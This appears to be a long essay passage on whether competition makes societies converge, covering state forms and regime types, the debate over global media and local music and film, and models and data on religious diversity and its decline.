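*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) covers a much longer period, recording the presence or absence of 46 military technologies in 373 societies over almost 10,000 years. World population, connections between regions, and the spread of iron and horse riding all strongly predicted changes in military technology. A society's own population, territory and quality of government made no major difference. Turchin and colleagues argue that once a weapon proved effective, neighbouring societies had to adopt it or risk their existence. The results fit this argument, but they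 would also fit ideas spreading along trade routes without any threat, since connected societies also learn from each other.

Both studies concern technology, where Dafoe's theory is most plausible. Adopting another country's technology may also have little effect on a state's values. Under Stalin, the Soviet Union bought American machinery and hired American engineers to strengthen a system opposed to American capitalism.

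Several findings would count against Dafoe's theory. One would be a feature that plainly reduced wealth and force yet persisted for centuries among states under intense competition. Another would be that states adopt useful technologies no faster when competition is fiercer, but Milner and Solstad found that they do adopt them faster. The theory would also lose much of its value if states converged just as strongly on features that do nothing for wealth or force, since something other than competition would then be making them alike. These tests are fair only if someone specifies beforehand which features matter. Otherwise a defender could dismiss every surviving difference as irrelevant to wealth and force, and no evidence could refute the theory.

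### Ministries, schools and constitutions

States have converged on many features that have no obvious military or economic use. In 1997 the sociologist John Meyer and three colleagues imagined that explorers had discovered an unknown society on a remote island. They predicted that it would soon have a constitution, ministries, a census, schools with a standard curriculum, and laws about citizens' rights, much like every other country and almost regardless of what the islanders needed. According to Meyer's approach, called world society theory, governments copy a shared model of a proper modern state. International organizations, consultants and professional associations spread the model, much as they do among firms.

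The political scientist Martha Finnemore documented a case of this. From the 1950s onwards, dozens of countries set up government offices for science policy. Countries with hardly any scientists set them up too, so the need to manage research can't explain the pattern. Finnemore traced it to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which taught member governments that a modern state should direct its science.

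Practice often differs from what is on paper. A constitution may guarantee free speech in a country that jails journalists, and a national curriculum may prescribe laboratory work for schools without laboratories. Meyer and colleagues expected this gap, because governments take the model from outside and apply it to societies with very different resources and traditions. Poor countries can also copy a ministry far more easily than they can fund its work.

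World society theory explains the formal similarities among states better than military and economic competition does. Much of this copying took place after 1945, when states were in less danger of conquest than before, and a science office with nothing to administer does not help a state win wars. Both theories can still be true if competition shapes weapons and industry while imitation shapes constitutions.

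States have similar stated purposes, since even very repressive constitutions promise rights and popular rule, but they differ enormously in how power is actually distributed. Comparing official documents would therefore understate how much states differ. Copying is not always superficial, though, since mass schooling really did spread. Corporate law showed nearly the opposite pattern, with rules about who holds power more alike than stated purposes.

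### Democracies and autocracies since 1989

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the best-known prediction that regimes would converge, in a 1989 essay, "The End of History?", and a 1992 book. He thought liberal democracy might be the end point of humanity's ideological evolution. This was a claim about ideals, so dictatorships could go on existing, but no rival system would again have the worldwide appeal that communism once had.

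Fukuyama argued that military rivalry and the desire for wealth push every country towards modern science, then industry and eventually markets, which resembles Dafoe's mechanism. But he acknowledged that these competitive pressures do not lead all the way to democracy, because an authoritarian government can also run an industrial economy. He attributed the final step to people's desire to be recognized as equals, which he thought only liberal democracy could satisfy.

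For some years events supported Fukuyama's thesis. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed 61 of 167 countries as free in 1989, or 37%. The share reached 47% in the mid-2000s. By 2024 it had fallen to 44%, with 85 countries free, 51 partly free and 59 not free. In every year since 2006, more countries had declined than improved.

V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, sorts countries into four types, and at the end of 2024 its count was as follows:

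| Type of regime | Countries |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 29 |
| Electoral democracy | 59 |
| Electoral autocracy | 56 |
| Closed autocracy | 35 |

V-Dem counts 88 democracies and 91 autocracies. The effective number of regime types at q = 1 is about 3.8 out of a possible 4, so by this measure the world's regimes are almost as varied as they can be. They are less evenly spread by population, since V-Dem finds that 72% of people live in autocracies. That figure depends heavily on India, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy and Freedom House as partly free.

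The counts are compatible with the claim about ideals. Most autocracies on V-Dem's list hold multiparty elections, which suggests that their rulers still find it useful to look democratic, as world society theory would predict. But the convergence is mostly in appearance, and people living under these governments still can't vote them out.

Autocracies survive partly because they can acquire most of what helps states compete. A government does not need free elections to build railways, collect taxes or equip an army, and China became the world's second-largest economy under one-party rule. Democracy may still have an economic advantage. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2019 that moving to democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% over 25 years. That is a large benefit to its citizens, but it is roughly 0.7% a year, which many other differences between countries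 can easily outweigh.

A poorly performing regime also faces less danger than it once did. North Korea has been extremely poor for decades, but its army, its nuclear weapons and Chinese support have kept it independent. Oil income lets some other rulers pay for police and subsidies without bargaining with taxpayers. As in Bebchuk and Roe's argument about controlling shareholders, the people who could reform the system are often the ones who would lose the most from reform. Competition may make a country poorer or weaker than its rivals without giving its rulers any reason to step down.

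When states did fight for survival, defeat could end a regime and discredit its values. The Allies destroyed the Nazi government in 1945 and occupied Germany and Japan, which both became lasting democracies (East Germany only after 1990). The ruling ideologies did not survive, even though the German and Japanese peoples did. The present variety of regimes has therefore lasted only a few decades, under unusually mild conditions. Dafoe's theory concerns much longer periods. If conquest became common again, or if one kind of regime gained a large and lasting advantage in growth, the number of types of regime could fall even if the number of states did not.

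## Global media and local taste

Nobody has to conquer a country to change what its people watch and listen to. In *Mass Communications and American Empire* (1969), the media scholar Herbert Schiller argued that exports of programmes, films and the American model of commercial broadcasting were giving the United States a new kind of empire. Critics in many countries took up the idea, usually under the name of media imperialism. It depends on a chain of claims:

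1. Foreign films, music and programmes, most of them American, become available almost everywhere.
2. People choose them in large numbers.
3. They displace what local artists and studios would otherwise have made.
4. People who consume them gradually adopt the values they carry.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because foreign media could be popular without displacing local media, and could displace local media without changing anyone's values. Few people dispute that foreign media are widely available. In a 1974 report for UNESCO, Kaarle Nordenstreng and Tapio Varis described the trade in television programmes as a one-way street leading mostly out of the United States. Streaming has since made foreign music and films much easier to get.

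### Half a century of pop charts

The best evidence on what people choose comes from music. *Pop Internationalism* (Ferreira and Waldfogel, 2010) uses about 1.2 million chart entries from 22 countries, covering 1960 to 2007. Ferreira and Waldfogel identified the artists' nationalities and estimated sales from chart positions, assuming that the number five song sells a fifth as much as the number one song.

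For the first 25 years, the results look much as Schiller would have predicted. Domestic artists' share of consumption fell steadily from the early 1960s to below half in the 1980s, but it then recovered to almost 70% in 2007. British artists, rather than American ones, had the largest share of international music trade for most of the period from the mid-1960s to 1990. Between 2003 and 2007, Sweden's share of that trade was 3.2 times its share of the 22 countries' GDP, compared with 1.2 times for the United States.

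The 70% figure gives the largest economies the most weight. The United States had 39% of the group's GDP, and American artists had about 90% of the American market, so roughly half of the 70% came from Americans listening to American artists. But the domestic share also rose in Sweden, Brazil and France, though it fell in Britain. An artist's nationality is also a loose guide to content. Ferreira and Waldfogel count Rihanna as American because she recorded her first album in the United States, and they count a Swedish band that sings in English as Swedish.

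They considered several reasons for the recovery, including local music television, the internet and radio quotas. France, for example, has required since 1996 that 40% of the music on the radio be French. Their estimate implies that a quota of this size raises the domestic share by about 80%, such as from 30% to 54%. As a check, they tested whether each supposed cause was already associated with the domestic share five years before it was introduced. This cast doubt on music television and the internet, but the result for quotas held up. Only four of the countries had quotas, so the size of the effect is uncertain. French music also gained ground in Belgium, where the French quota did not apply, which suggests that the quota did more than make stations play songs nobody wanted.

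### What people stream

*Local Trends in Global Music Streaming* (Way, Garcia-Gathright and Cramer, 2020) found that Spotify listeners' preference for local music grew between 2014 and 2019. If price had been protecting local music, streaming should have weakened that preference, because a subscriber usually pays nothing extra to hear a foreign song. The researchers, all at Spotify, analyzed over three trillion streams using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. They added terms for a shared language and for music from the listener's own country.

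Estimates for the 51 countries where Spotify operated throughout the period imply that people streamed domestic music about 14 times as much as comparable foreign music at the start and about 19 times as much at the end. A common language and geographical closeness also came to have more influence on what people streamed. People who joined Spotify later tended to prefer more local music, which could have produced a trend without anyone's taste changing. But the preference for domestic music also rose among people who had joined in the same year. Earlier research on paid downloads had found that this preference was falling, so digital distribution does not always favour local artists.

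Bello and Garcia (2021), in *Cultural Divergence in popular music*, compared Spotify's top 200 songs across 39 countries from 2017 to mid-2020. National charts had less and less in common until about the end of 2019, when the trend levelled off. Fewer songs charted in many countries at once. But countries that already had similar tastes grew more alike while moving away from other groups. Spain's charts, for example, became more like those of its former colonies in Latin America, such as Mexico, and less like Sweden's.

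Bello and Garcia doubt that tastes changed so much in three years. They suggest instead that cheaper recording and distribution allowed more artists to release music, including many whom record companies would have turned down. If so, people had already wanted more local music than the old industry supplied.

Other data are more mixed. *The Sound of Diversity* (Cuntz, Muscarnera and Sahli, 2025) examines iTunes charts in 17 countries from 2013 to 2022. Local music gained ground in Japan, Italy, Germany and South Africa, but lost ground in Britain, Brazil, Spain, Belgium, Australia and Mexico. iTunes sells downloads, a shrinking business whose remaining customers may have unusual tastes. The Brazilian result is a reason for caution, because the *Midyear Report* (2026) from Luminate, a company that tracks the entertainment business, places Brazil among the markets where local artists are most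 dominant.

Local music mostly does well in the newest figures. According to Luminate, local artists received 83.6% of streams in India in the first half of 2026. *India's new music stars go independent* (Kohli, 2026) reports that Spotify royalties for music in Telugu, a language of southern India, more than doubled in a year. *All the streams. Where are the crowds?* (Martua, 2026) describes how local music also dominates the streaming charts across Southeast Asia. Even in the United States, about a third of streams now go to foreign artists. That is much more than in Ferreira and Waldfogel's data, but Luminate counts Puerto Rico separately and measures listening differently. Songs in 16 languages reached Spotify's global top 50 in 2025, more than twice the number of languages in 2020, according to Music Week's *Spotify breaks down $11bn payout to music industry*.

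Popular music therefore gives little support to the claim that foreign content displaces local content everywhere. However, Cuntz and colleagues find low shares of local music in Ireland, New Zealand and Canada, which all share English with much larger exporters. Luminate ranks Switzerland, whose main languages are those of Germany, France and Italy, as the most mixed market. Having its own language seems to give a country's musicians a niche that foreign stars can't easily enter.

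Charts also don't measure music that never reached them. The domestic share could rise because a country's pop stars prospered, even as a village's wedding songs disappeared.

### Why Hollywood does better abroad

Film supports Schiller's argument better. Ferreira and Waldfogel cite figures showing that Hollywood took 64% of cinema revenue in the 15 countries of the European Union in 2001. They use the work of the economist John Sutton to explain how this can happen. Studios spend nearly all of a film's cost before anybody buys a ticket. If audiences everywhere agree on what makes a film better, such as spectacular effects or famous actors, then a studio that sells to 50 countries can outspend one that sells to a single country, and its films will be more attractive because its market is larger. This is positive frequency dependence, the same advantage of size that helps large languages.

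A large budget is less of an advantage when people disagree about what is good. It won't make a country song appeal to somebody who wants rap. Songs are also cheap to record, and Bello and Garcia note that their success is harder to predict than that of films, whose earnings depend heavily on budget and cast. Cowen similarly writes that action and heroism translate well across cultures, but comedy and drama usually need local accents.

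High fixed costs can also eliminate a local product that many people still want. Suppose a film for a small country costs $10 million to make, and a million people would pay $12 each to see it. If 30% of them choose a Hollywood film instead, revenue falls to $8.4 million and no studio will make the local film, even though 700,000 people still prefer it. Ferreira and Waldfogel describe a theoretical model by Patrick Francois and Tanguy van Ypersele in which a tariff on foreign films can leave people better off for this sort of reason.

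Still, Hollywood does not dominate every market. The Chinese animated film *Ne Zha 2* earned more than $2 billion in 2025, almost all of it in China, where the audience is large enough to pay for expensive films. Netflix reported that about a third of viewing in the first half of 2025 went to titles in languages other than English. Such titles can therefore find large audiences, but this is not evidence that people prefer local ones, because the figure includes viewing such as a Brazilian watching a Korean thriller.

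### Global companies and borrowed forms

Netflix and Spotify show why a global distributor may still offer local content. A company that wants subscribers in Italy, for example, has good reason to offer Italian music. When MTV, the American music channel, launched a European service in 1987, it broadcast the same English-language programmes across the continent. Over the next two decades, it opened channels for individual countries, in their own languages and with more of their own artists.

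But the distributor still has considerable power over what people hear. Bello and Garcia cite Spotify's estimate that up to a fifth of its streams come from algorithmic recommendations. Whether these recommendations favour local music depends on the algorithm. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024) discusses an earlier study of users of the music website Last.fm. In that study, one traditional recommendation method tended to favour local music in most countries, but the researchers worried that other methods could shift listening towards a few dominant exporters. A single software update can affect hundreds of local scenes at once if they all rely on the same distributor.

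Local artists may also work in global forms. *The Times They Are A-Changin'* (2026), a study of web searches, finds that pop accounts for 53% of the genres associated with the music people look up worldwide, followed by hip-hop at 13% and Latin music at 11%. Regions still differ, and Latin music is especially prominent in South America. Many local successes are hybrids. Martua describes Indonesian *hipdut*, which combines hip-hop with *dangdut*, and Cuntz and colleagues point to rap in German, French and Italian. It is unclear whether German rap should count as a loss of variety, because it makes German music sound more like American music, or as a gain, because it is a new kind of rap.

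Schiller, who took the pessimistic view, replied to critics in 1991 that a Brazilian soap opera that sells advertising can promote consumerism just as well as an American one. On this version of the thesis, figures on the nationality of artists are irrelevant, since local producers have adopted the foreign model along with its values. This is a serious objection to measuring culture by nationality, but it also makes the thesis much harder to refute, because any successful local programme with advertisements now counts in its favour. The argument then rests almost entirely on the claim that media change what people value.

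### Do programmes change values?

The political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart examined this claim in *Cosmopolitan Communications* (2009). They argue that several barriers, which they call firewalls, limit the influence of foreign media on a country's culture. A country may import little foreign media, its government may censor what comes in, and many of its people may be too poor to have access. People who do watch foreign programmes judge them by values they have already learned from their families, schools and communities. Using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, they concluded that exposure to foreign media need not erase national differences, which had persisted even among societies very open to outside information.

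Poverty, censorship and trade barriers only keep people from seeing foreign programmes, so they offer no protection once a country becomes rich and open. Viewers' existing values are the barrier that could last. The survey is weak evidence of how well they work as a barrier, because its media questions don't separate foreign programmes from domestic ones. Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz studied this barrier more directly in the 1980s by showing the American soap opera *Dallas* to groups in Israel, the United States and Japan and recording what they said about it. In one episode, a character leaves her husband and takes her baby to the home of her former lover and his father. A group of Arab viewers remembered her returning to her own father, which made more sense to them.

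East Germany provides something closer to an experiment. Most East Germans could receive West German television, but the signal did not reach people around Dresden. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) found that access to it made East Germans more satisfied with life under communism, apparently because it entertained them. Leonardo Bursztyn and Davide Cantoni (2016) found that, after reunification, people from areas with reception bought more of the kinds of product advertised heavily on Western television but did not spend more overall. The programmes therefore left their general willingness to consume much as it was, which fits poorly with Schiller's version.

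Foreign television can also affect more personal choices. Ferreira and Waldfogel cite research by Anne-Célia Disdier, Keith Head and Thierry Mayer, who found that it led French parents to choose fewer traditional names and more American ones, such as Dylan and Brenda. A name is an important symbol, but parents who choose an American one can still raise their child much as they would have otherwise.

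The strongest evidence that television changes values comes from domestic programmes. Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues (2012) found that women in Brazil had fewer children after the Globo network, known for its soap operas, reached their area. Most leading female characters in these soaps had one child or none. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster found that women in rural India became less accepting of wife-beating and less likely to prefer sons after cable television arrived. Many of the most popular programmes there were Indian serials about city life.

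Schiller was therefore right that television can change what people value, but the programmes don't have to be foreign. In these cases they spread the values of a country's cities to its villages, which reduces variety inside the country. Statistics on the share of local content would not show this loss, and people might even count it as a success for national culture. Some of the changes were clearly improvements, and few people would want to preserve tolerance of wife-beating for the sake of variety.

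### Is a wider choice enough?

Cowen argues for judging trade by what each person can choose, partly because the diversity that exists in the world differs from the diversity people can actually enjoy. The world of 1450 was very diverse, but a peasant who never left the district couldn't enjoy that diversity. He also argues that supposedly pure traditions were usually mixtures already. The Ndebele of South Africa, for instance, are famous for their beadwork, but the beads originally came from what is now the Czech Republic.

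Between 1961 and 2009, the diversity of food supplies fell between countries but rose within them. *Increasing Homogeneity in Global Food Supplies* (Khoury et al., 2014) used United Nations data on more than 50 crops in 152 countries. The average similarity between countries' food supplies rose by about 36%, while the typical country came to draw on more crops and depend less on its main staple. Wheat, soybeans and palm oil spread widely, while millet, sorghum, yams and other regional staples became less important.

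The data describe what was available nationally, so they don't show that each person ate a more varied diet. They also count all wheat as one crop and leave out many minor local plants. A valley that replaced a dozen kinds of local grain with imported bread and cooking oil could appear in the figures to have gained variety.

Critics of Cowen's argument can reply that wider choice is no substitute for separate traditions, because somebody has to keep producing the works people choose from. A gamelan, the percussion orchestra of Java and Bali, needs players who have practised together for years and listeners who can tell a good performance from a poor one. People in Ohio can now stream the recordings, but if young Javanese also come to listen to a little of everything, there may be few new recordings worth hearing, though the old ones will remain available. Cowen concedes that wider choice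 can make small cultures less distinctive, and he credits their achievements to an "ethos", a shared confidence in their own way of seeing things. Renaissance Florence, for example, rarely had more than 80,000 people. When Cowen wrote, Bhutan charged tourists $200 a day, partly to keep outside influence away.

Cowen can answer that foreign buyers sometimes keep a tradition going, as they did for Inuit sculptors and for throat singers in Tuva. Foreign demand is best at preserving things that outsiders can enjoy without sharing the beliefs behind them. It is less effective at preserving values, because holding a value requires acting on it consistently, whereas people can switch between Thai and Mexican food from one day to the next.

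## The survival of religious variety

Religions resemble value systems more closely than languages or pop songs do. Most tell their members how to live and expect them to do it consistently, and many forbid people to join a second one. They have competed for members for more than two thousand years. In that time a few world religions replaced a great many local ones and then split into many churches, schools and movements.

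### Fewer religions, more churches

Nobody knows how many religions there were when most peoples had their own gods, ancestors and sacred places. Buddhism, Christianity and Islam spread far from their first homes partly because they accepted converts from any people and had texts that carried the same teaching from place to place. Rulers often helped them spread. The emperor Theodosius outlawed pagan sacrifice in the Roman Empire in the 390s, and Lithuania's grand duke converted his country in the 1380s after marrying the Polish queen. In sub-Saharan Africa, Christians and Muslims together were less than a quarter of the population in 1900, and today they are the great majority.

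*How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), a study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, divides the world's people into seven groups:

| Group | Share of world population, 2020 | Change since 2010 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 28.8% | −1.8 |
| Muslims | 25.6% | +1.8 |
| No religious affiliation | 24.2% | +0.9 |
| Hindus | 14.9% | −0.1 |
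| Buddhists | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| All other religions | 2.2% | little change |
| Jews | 0.2% | little change |

Sikhs, Daoists, Jains, Baha'is, Shintoists and the followers of every folk or traditional religion together make up that 2.2%. The figure somewhat exaggerates the loss, because about two thirds of the world's unaffiliated people live in China, where many who claim no religion still tend their ancestors' graves.

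Meanwhile, the large religions have become more varied internally. The Center for the Study of Global Christianity counts more than 45,000 Christian denominations, though it counts a church once for each country it works in, so the Catholic Church accounts for over 200. Many splits were about values. Baptists in the United States divided over slavery in 1845, and about a quarter of the United Methodist Church's American congregations left between 2019 and 2023, mostly over homosexuality. In Zanette's model of language, too, the leading type gains recruits, who then diverge from one another. Like the languages that grew out of Latin, the new churches have far more in common with one another than the religions they replaced did, but people who share a scripture can still disagree about whether slavery is wrong.

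Pew's seven groups are too broad to show any of this. In Latin America, a Pew survey published in 2014 found that 84% of adults had been raised Catholic but only 69% now identified as Catholic, while 9% had been raised Protestant and 19% now identified as Protestant. That shift doesn't appear in the seven-group data because Catholics and Protestants are both counted as Christians.

### Variety between countries

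*Religious Diversity Around the World* (Tong, 2026) scores 201 countries and territories from 0, where everyone belongs to one religious group, to 10, where the seven groups it counts are equally large. The score rescales the chance that two random residents belong to different groups. That chance is about 80% in Singapore, which has the highest score (9.3), 50% in the United States (5.8) and 7% in Pakistan (0.8).

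In 194 of the 201 places, a single group makes up at least half the population, and in 43 it makes up at least 95%. The world as a whole scores about 9.0 on the same formula, nearly as high as Singapore, yet only 1% of people live in a place that scores 7 or more. Most religious variety therefore comes from differences between countries, as in the simulations where each language prevailed in its own half of the territory.

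Religious diversity scores changed little between 2010 and 2020. When they did change, it was usually because Christians had stopped identifying with any religion. The American score rose because the Christian majority shrank by 14 points to 64%, while the Dutch score fell because the unaffiliated, already numerous, grew by 9 points to 54%. The same trend can raise a diversity score for decades and then lower it. A country that went from entirely Christian to entirely unaffiliated would score 0 at both ends and peak halfway, so a rising score may only mean that one group is partway through replacing another.

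### A forecast of disappearance

Abrams, Yaple and Wiener (2011) predicted in *A mathematical model of social group competition* that such a takeover would continue until it was complete. They reused the equation for language death, with x as the share of people who have no religious affiliation. They replaced a language's status with u, the perceived utility of having no religion, which includes social, economic, political and spiritual benefits.

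They fitted the equation to 85 sets of census figures from nine countries. Each place had its own u, but all of them shared one exponent a and one speed c. The fit was best with a near 1 and c at about 0.2. Setting a to exactly 1 leaves

dx/dt = c·x(1 − x)(2u − 1)

The more attractive option eventually prevails from any starting share, as with languages when a = 1. Non-affiliation was the more attractive option in these societies (u above one half), so Abrams and colleagues concluded that religion there would tend toward disappearance. They estimated u at 0.56 for the Netherlands and predicted that nearly 70% of the population would be unaffiliated by mid-century.

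The Dutch forecast can now be checked against data for 2025. In this equation the odds of being unaffiliated, x/(1 − x), grow at a constant rate of c(2u − 1), which is 2.4% a year for the Netherlands. According to Statistics Netherlands' *Limburg is the only province where most people still identify as religious* (2026), 45% of people aged 15 and over had no religion in 2010. Starting from that share, the equation predicts 54% by 2025 and 68% by 2050. The actual figure for 2025 was 58%.

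The forecast was therefore too cautious so far, but this is poor evidence that religion will disappear. Breslavsky (2011), in *An improved mathematical model of social group competition*, fitted the same Dutch history with a different assumption, that members of a small group do more for one another than members of a large one. Belonging then becomes more rewarding as a group shrinks, and both groups survive. Breslavsky tried two versions. Starting all the models from 45% in 2010 gives these results:

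| | Unaffiliated in 2025 | Unaffiliated in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Abrams and colleagues | 54% | 100% |
| Breslavsky, first version | 49% | 73% |
| Breslavsky, second version | 50% | 85% |
| Observed | 58% | not yet known |

All three projections were too low, and the one that predicts disappearance came closest, but they could all be adjusted to rise faster. They disagree mainly about the last quarter of the population, and the Netherlands is still far from the point where that disagreement could be tested.

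The value of a matters as much. Abrams and colleagues found that a broad range of values near 1 fit the data about equally well, and they acknowledge that a small group can last indefinitely if a is slightly below 1. With u still at 0.56, an a of 0.9 would leave 8% of the Dutch religious forever, and an a of 0.8 would leave 23%. The data can't distinguish these cases well enough to support a claim about extinction.

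There are other reasons for doubt. The sample covers 85 regions in nine countries (Australia, Austria, Canada, the Czech Republic, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Switzerland), so it provides little evidence about Nigeria or Pakistan, and regions of the same country are not independent cases. The only evidence that non-affiliation has the higher utility is that it grew, so utility describes the trend more than it explains it.

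The equation also treats religion as a single competitor, so a fall in the total can hide groups that are holding steady or growing. Between 2010 and 2025, Dutch Catholics fell from 27% to 16% of the population and Protestants from 18% to 12%, but Muslims and members of other religious groups rose from 10% to 13%. Their share of religious people grew from under a fifth to nearly a third.

Abrams and colleagues also simulated a society of two cliques in which links within a clique were 100 times as common as links between them. Surprisingly, non-affiliation still won everywhere, only later. But in the language simulations, separation let both languages survive. The difference comes from the value of a. When a is above 1, a local majority can resist a rival that is stronger elsewhere. When a = 1, rarity doesn't hold back the more attractive option, so a few contacts are enough for it to spread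 into a clique.

### What a plateau can refute

The share of Dutch people with no religious affiliation has changed little recently, from 57% in 2021 to 56% in 2024 and 58% in 2025. The forecast implied a rise of about 2 points from 2021 to 2025, which is no more than the survey's recent year-to-year swings, so this pause does not refute the forecast.

The pause in religious decline has lasted longer in the United States. America Magazine (2025) reports Pew's finding that Christians fell from 78% of adults in 2007 to 62% in 2023–24, with little change after 2019. Yearly figures in Smith's (2025) *Religion Holds Steady in America* put the combined share of atheists, agnostics and people who are "nothing in particular" between 28% and 31% from 2020 to 2025. The *2025 PRRI Census of American Religion*, which covers 40,000 adults, also puts the unaffiliated at 28%, up from 21% in 2013, but dates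 the plateau only to the past year.

Pew put the unaffiliated at 16% in 2007. If their odds had kept growing as they did from 2007 to 2020, the share would have reached about 34% by 2025, well outside the survey's margin of error of 1.9 points. The comparison is rough because Pew moved from telephone interviews to mostly online and paper questionnaires, but it is still good evidence against a constant u in the United States. Abrams and colleagues allowed that utility might change abruptly, but their equation does not predict when.

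The long decline may still be continuing despite the plateau. Smith finds that 83% of the oldest Americans identify with a religion, against 55% of those born between 1995 and 2002. About 6% of adults die in five years. Replacing them with people as religious as that younger group would raise the unaffiliated share by just under 2 points, which a survey of this size could easily miss. But no generation has become much more or less religious since 2020, so the decline from people leaving religion during their lives has stopped, at least for now. This is stronger evidence against the model's mechanism, in which people convert because of those around them, than against the direction of change it predicts.

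There is no clear sign of a revival either. Adults born since 2003 are about as religious as those slightly older, but Smith notes that earlier generations also started out about as religious as their predecessors and later became less religious than them. In PRRI's data, 35% of young men were religiously unaffiliated in both 2013 and 2025, while the share among young women rose from 29% to 43%.

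Affiliation is also a weak measure of whether people live by their religion. In the Dutch province of Limburg, 58% of people identify with a religion, mostly Catholicism, but only 8% attend a service at least monthly. In Zeeland, fewer people identify with a religion, but the attendance rate is more than twice as high. Crokidakis (2024), in *Nonequilibrium phase transitions and absorbing states*, models committed believers, nominal believers and the unaffiliated as separate groups. Committed believers lose interest at a rate p, regardless of whom they meet, and convert unaffiliated people they meet at a rate w. If p is greater than w, religion disappears. If p is slightly smaller than w, all three groups survive, and if it is much smaller, the unaffiliated disappear.

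When the model is fitted to Presbyterian membership in Northern Ireland from 1951 to 2011, the rates p and w are 0.043 and 0.047. All three groups survive, but the model predicts that only about 9% of people end up committed and 89% unaffiliated. With seven data points and two rates so close together, the fit can't reliably distinguish survival from extinction. It does suggest studying how fast committed members drift away and how well they recruit.

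### Marriage, teaching and births

Most religious people got their religion from their parents, and children are much more likely to take up a parent's religion when both parents share it. Bisin, Topa and Verdier (2004) measured this in *Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States*, using surveys from 1972 to 1996. Two Protestant parents had a Protestant child 92% of the time, and the equivalent figures were 86% for two Catholic parents and 93% for two Jewish parents. When one parent was Protestant and the other Catholic, 51% of the children were Protestant, 31% Catholic and 17% neither.

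People married within their religion far more often than they would have by chance. Catholics were 4% of the sample in Tennessee, yet 66% of them had married Catholics. Jews were under 2% in Illinois, yet 91% of them had married Jews.

Bisin and Verdier's theory of cultural transmission predicts this kind of behaviour, and the study estimates how much parents would have to care about their children's religion to produce it. On its scale, Protestants' aversion to having a Catholic child is 125 and Catholics' aversion to having a Protestant one is 153, while all the figures for Jews are above 500. Bisin and colleagues roughly convert the figures for Jews into $10–20 million per child, which is hard to take literally. They point out that their method can overestimate the strength of a preference when staying apart is easy, for example if prejudice keeps Jews out of other marriages anyway.

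The estimates weaken the theory's most reassuring result, that a group tries harder as it becomes rarer. Minorities made more effort than large majorities, but effort fell among very small groups because it was so hard for them to meet suitable spouses and teach their children. For Protestants and Catholics, parental teaching peaked when the group made up about 75% of a state's population.

Bisin and colleagues then simulated the distant future, and variety mostly vanished. When they started from the religious mix of California or Texas, the population ended up about 90% Protestant, with the rest in a residual group of mostly people without a religion. When they started from that of New York or Illinois, everyone became Jewish. Catholics died out in both cases. These outcomes take up to 45 generations, and Bisin and colleagues warn against reading them as forecasts. The Jewish outcome disappeared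 when they treated black and white Protestants as separate groups, then returned when they slightly changed one estimate. The simulations still undermine the simpler prediction that intermarriage must make American Jews vanish, which assumed that people would not respond to becoming rarer. But the simulated residual group settled at about 10%, and people with no religion are now 28% of American adults, so either parents' preferences or the rate at which people leave their religion must have changed since the 1990s.

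Averages for a whole religion can mislead. A 2020 Pew survey found that 61% of American Jews who had married in the previous decade had a non-Jewish spouse, but almost all married Orthodox Jews had a Jewish one. The Orthodox were 3% of Jews aged 65 and over and 17% of those under 30. A religion can survive through its most separate members while the rest assimilate, and its average values will then change.

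High birth rates help such groups grow. Without converts, a group grows if couples average more than two children who stay in it. The Amish, a Protestant group who limit their use of modern technology, have about six children per couple and keep roughly 85% of them, so each generation is about two and a half times as large as the last. Their population has grown from around 5,000 in 1900 to more than 400,000. The Shakers, who required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have almost none.

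Births matter worldwide too. Between 2010 and 2020, the number of Muslims rose by 347 million and the number of Christians by 122 million, according to Pew figures reported in Christianity Daily's *Christianity's Global Share Declines, Still Largest Faith Group, Study Finds*. Pew attributes the Muslim increase to natural population growth, according to Middle East Eye's *Islam is world's fastest-growing religion, new Pew study finds* (2025), and the Christian loss of share mainly to people leaving the religion. Neither change has much to do with conversion between the two religions. The Muslim advantage may shrink, since birth rates have fallen steeply in many Muslim countries and Iran's is below the replacement level.

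### Costly demands and toleration

Many religions that keep their members also require a lot of them, such as distinctive clothes, a restricted diet or a tenth of their income. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in the 1990s that such demands can make a church stronger even if they are useless in themselves. Members get more from a congregation when the others put more into it, so half-hearted members enjoy the singing and the support while making both worse for everyone else. Since a church can't easily measure enthusiasm, it can screen out these members with demands that only enthusiasts will accept.

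Suppose half of a congregation gives five hours a week and the other half gives one, for an average of three. For each hour of that average, committed members get 10 units of benefit from belonging and half-hearted members get 3, so they get 30 and 9. The church then imposes a dress code that reduces every member's benefit by 16. The half-hearted leave, because the dress code would take away more than the 9 units they get. The average rises to five hours, and committed members get 50 − 16 = 34, up from 30. The half-hearted have no reason to return, because even the improved congregation would give them only 15 units, less than the 16 they would lose to the dress code.

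The benefits of strictness have a limit. McBride (2015), in *Why churches need free-riders*, argues that people often give more after longer exposure to a religion, so some half-hearted visitors later become committed members. A church that screens them all out has to depend on its members' children for new members. Attendance rates can also overstate the effect of strictness. Among the Dutch, 53% of Protestants attend monthly, compared with 14% of Catholics, but this could be because lukewarm Protestants have stopped calling themselves Protestant.

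None of these methods works well against a determined state. After Louis XIV withdrew toleration from French Protestants in 1685, perhaps 200,000 fled and most of the others had to convert, at least outwardly. In Japan, though, missionaries who returned in the nineteenth century found tens of thousands of people whose families had secretly passed on a form of Christianity for over two hundred years. But secret groups can't build schools or recruit openly, and rulers who enforced a single faith once kept most of Europe's dissenting movements small.

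Toleration lets splits turn into lasting churches, and strict groups often need more of it than others. The Amish, for example, refuse to send their children to school after the eighth grade, which is legal because the United States Supreme Court exempted them in 1972. A group that lives by unusual values may thus depend on the tolerance of a majority that doesn't share them.

### Does competition strengthen religion?

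Once the state stops favoring one religion, religions have to compete for members. The sociologist Peter Berger argued in the 1960s that this weakens all of them, because each religion seems less plausible when people can see many others. From the late 1980s onwards, Roger Finke and Rodney Stark argued instead that competition increases participation, because churches, like firms, work harder and cater to a wider range of tastes when they have rivals.

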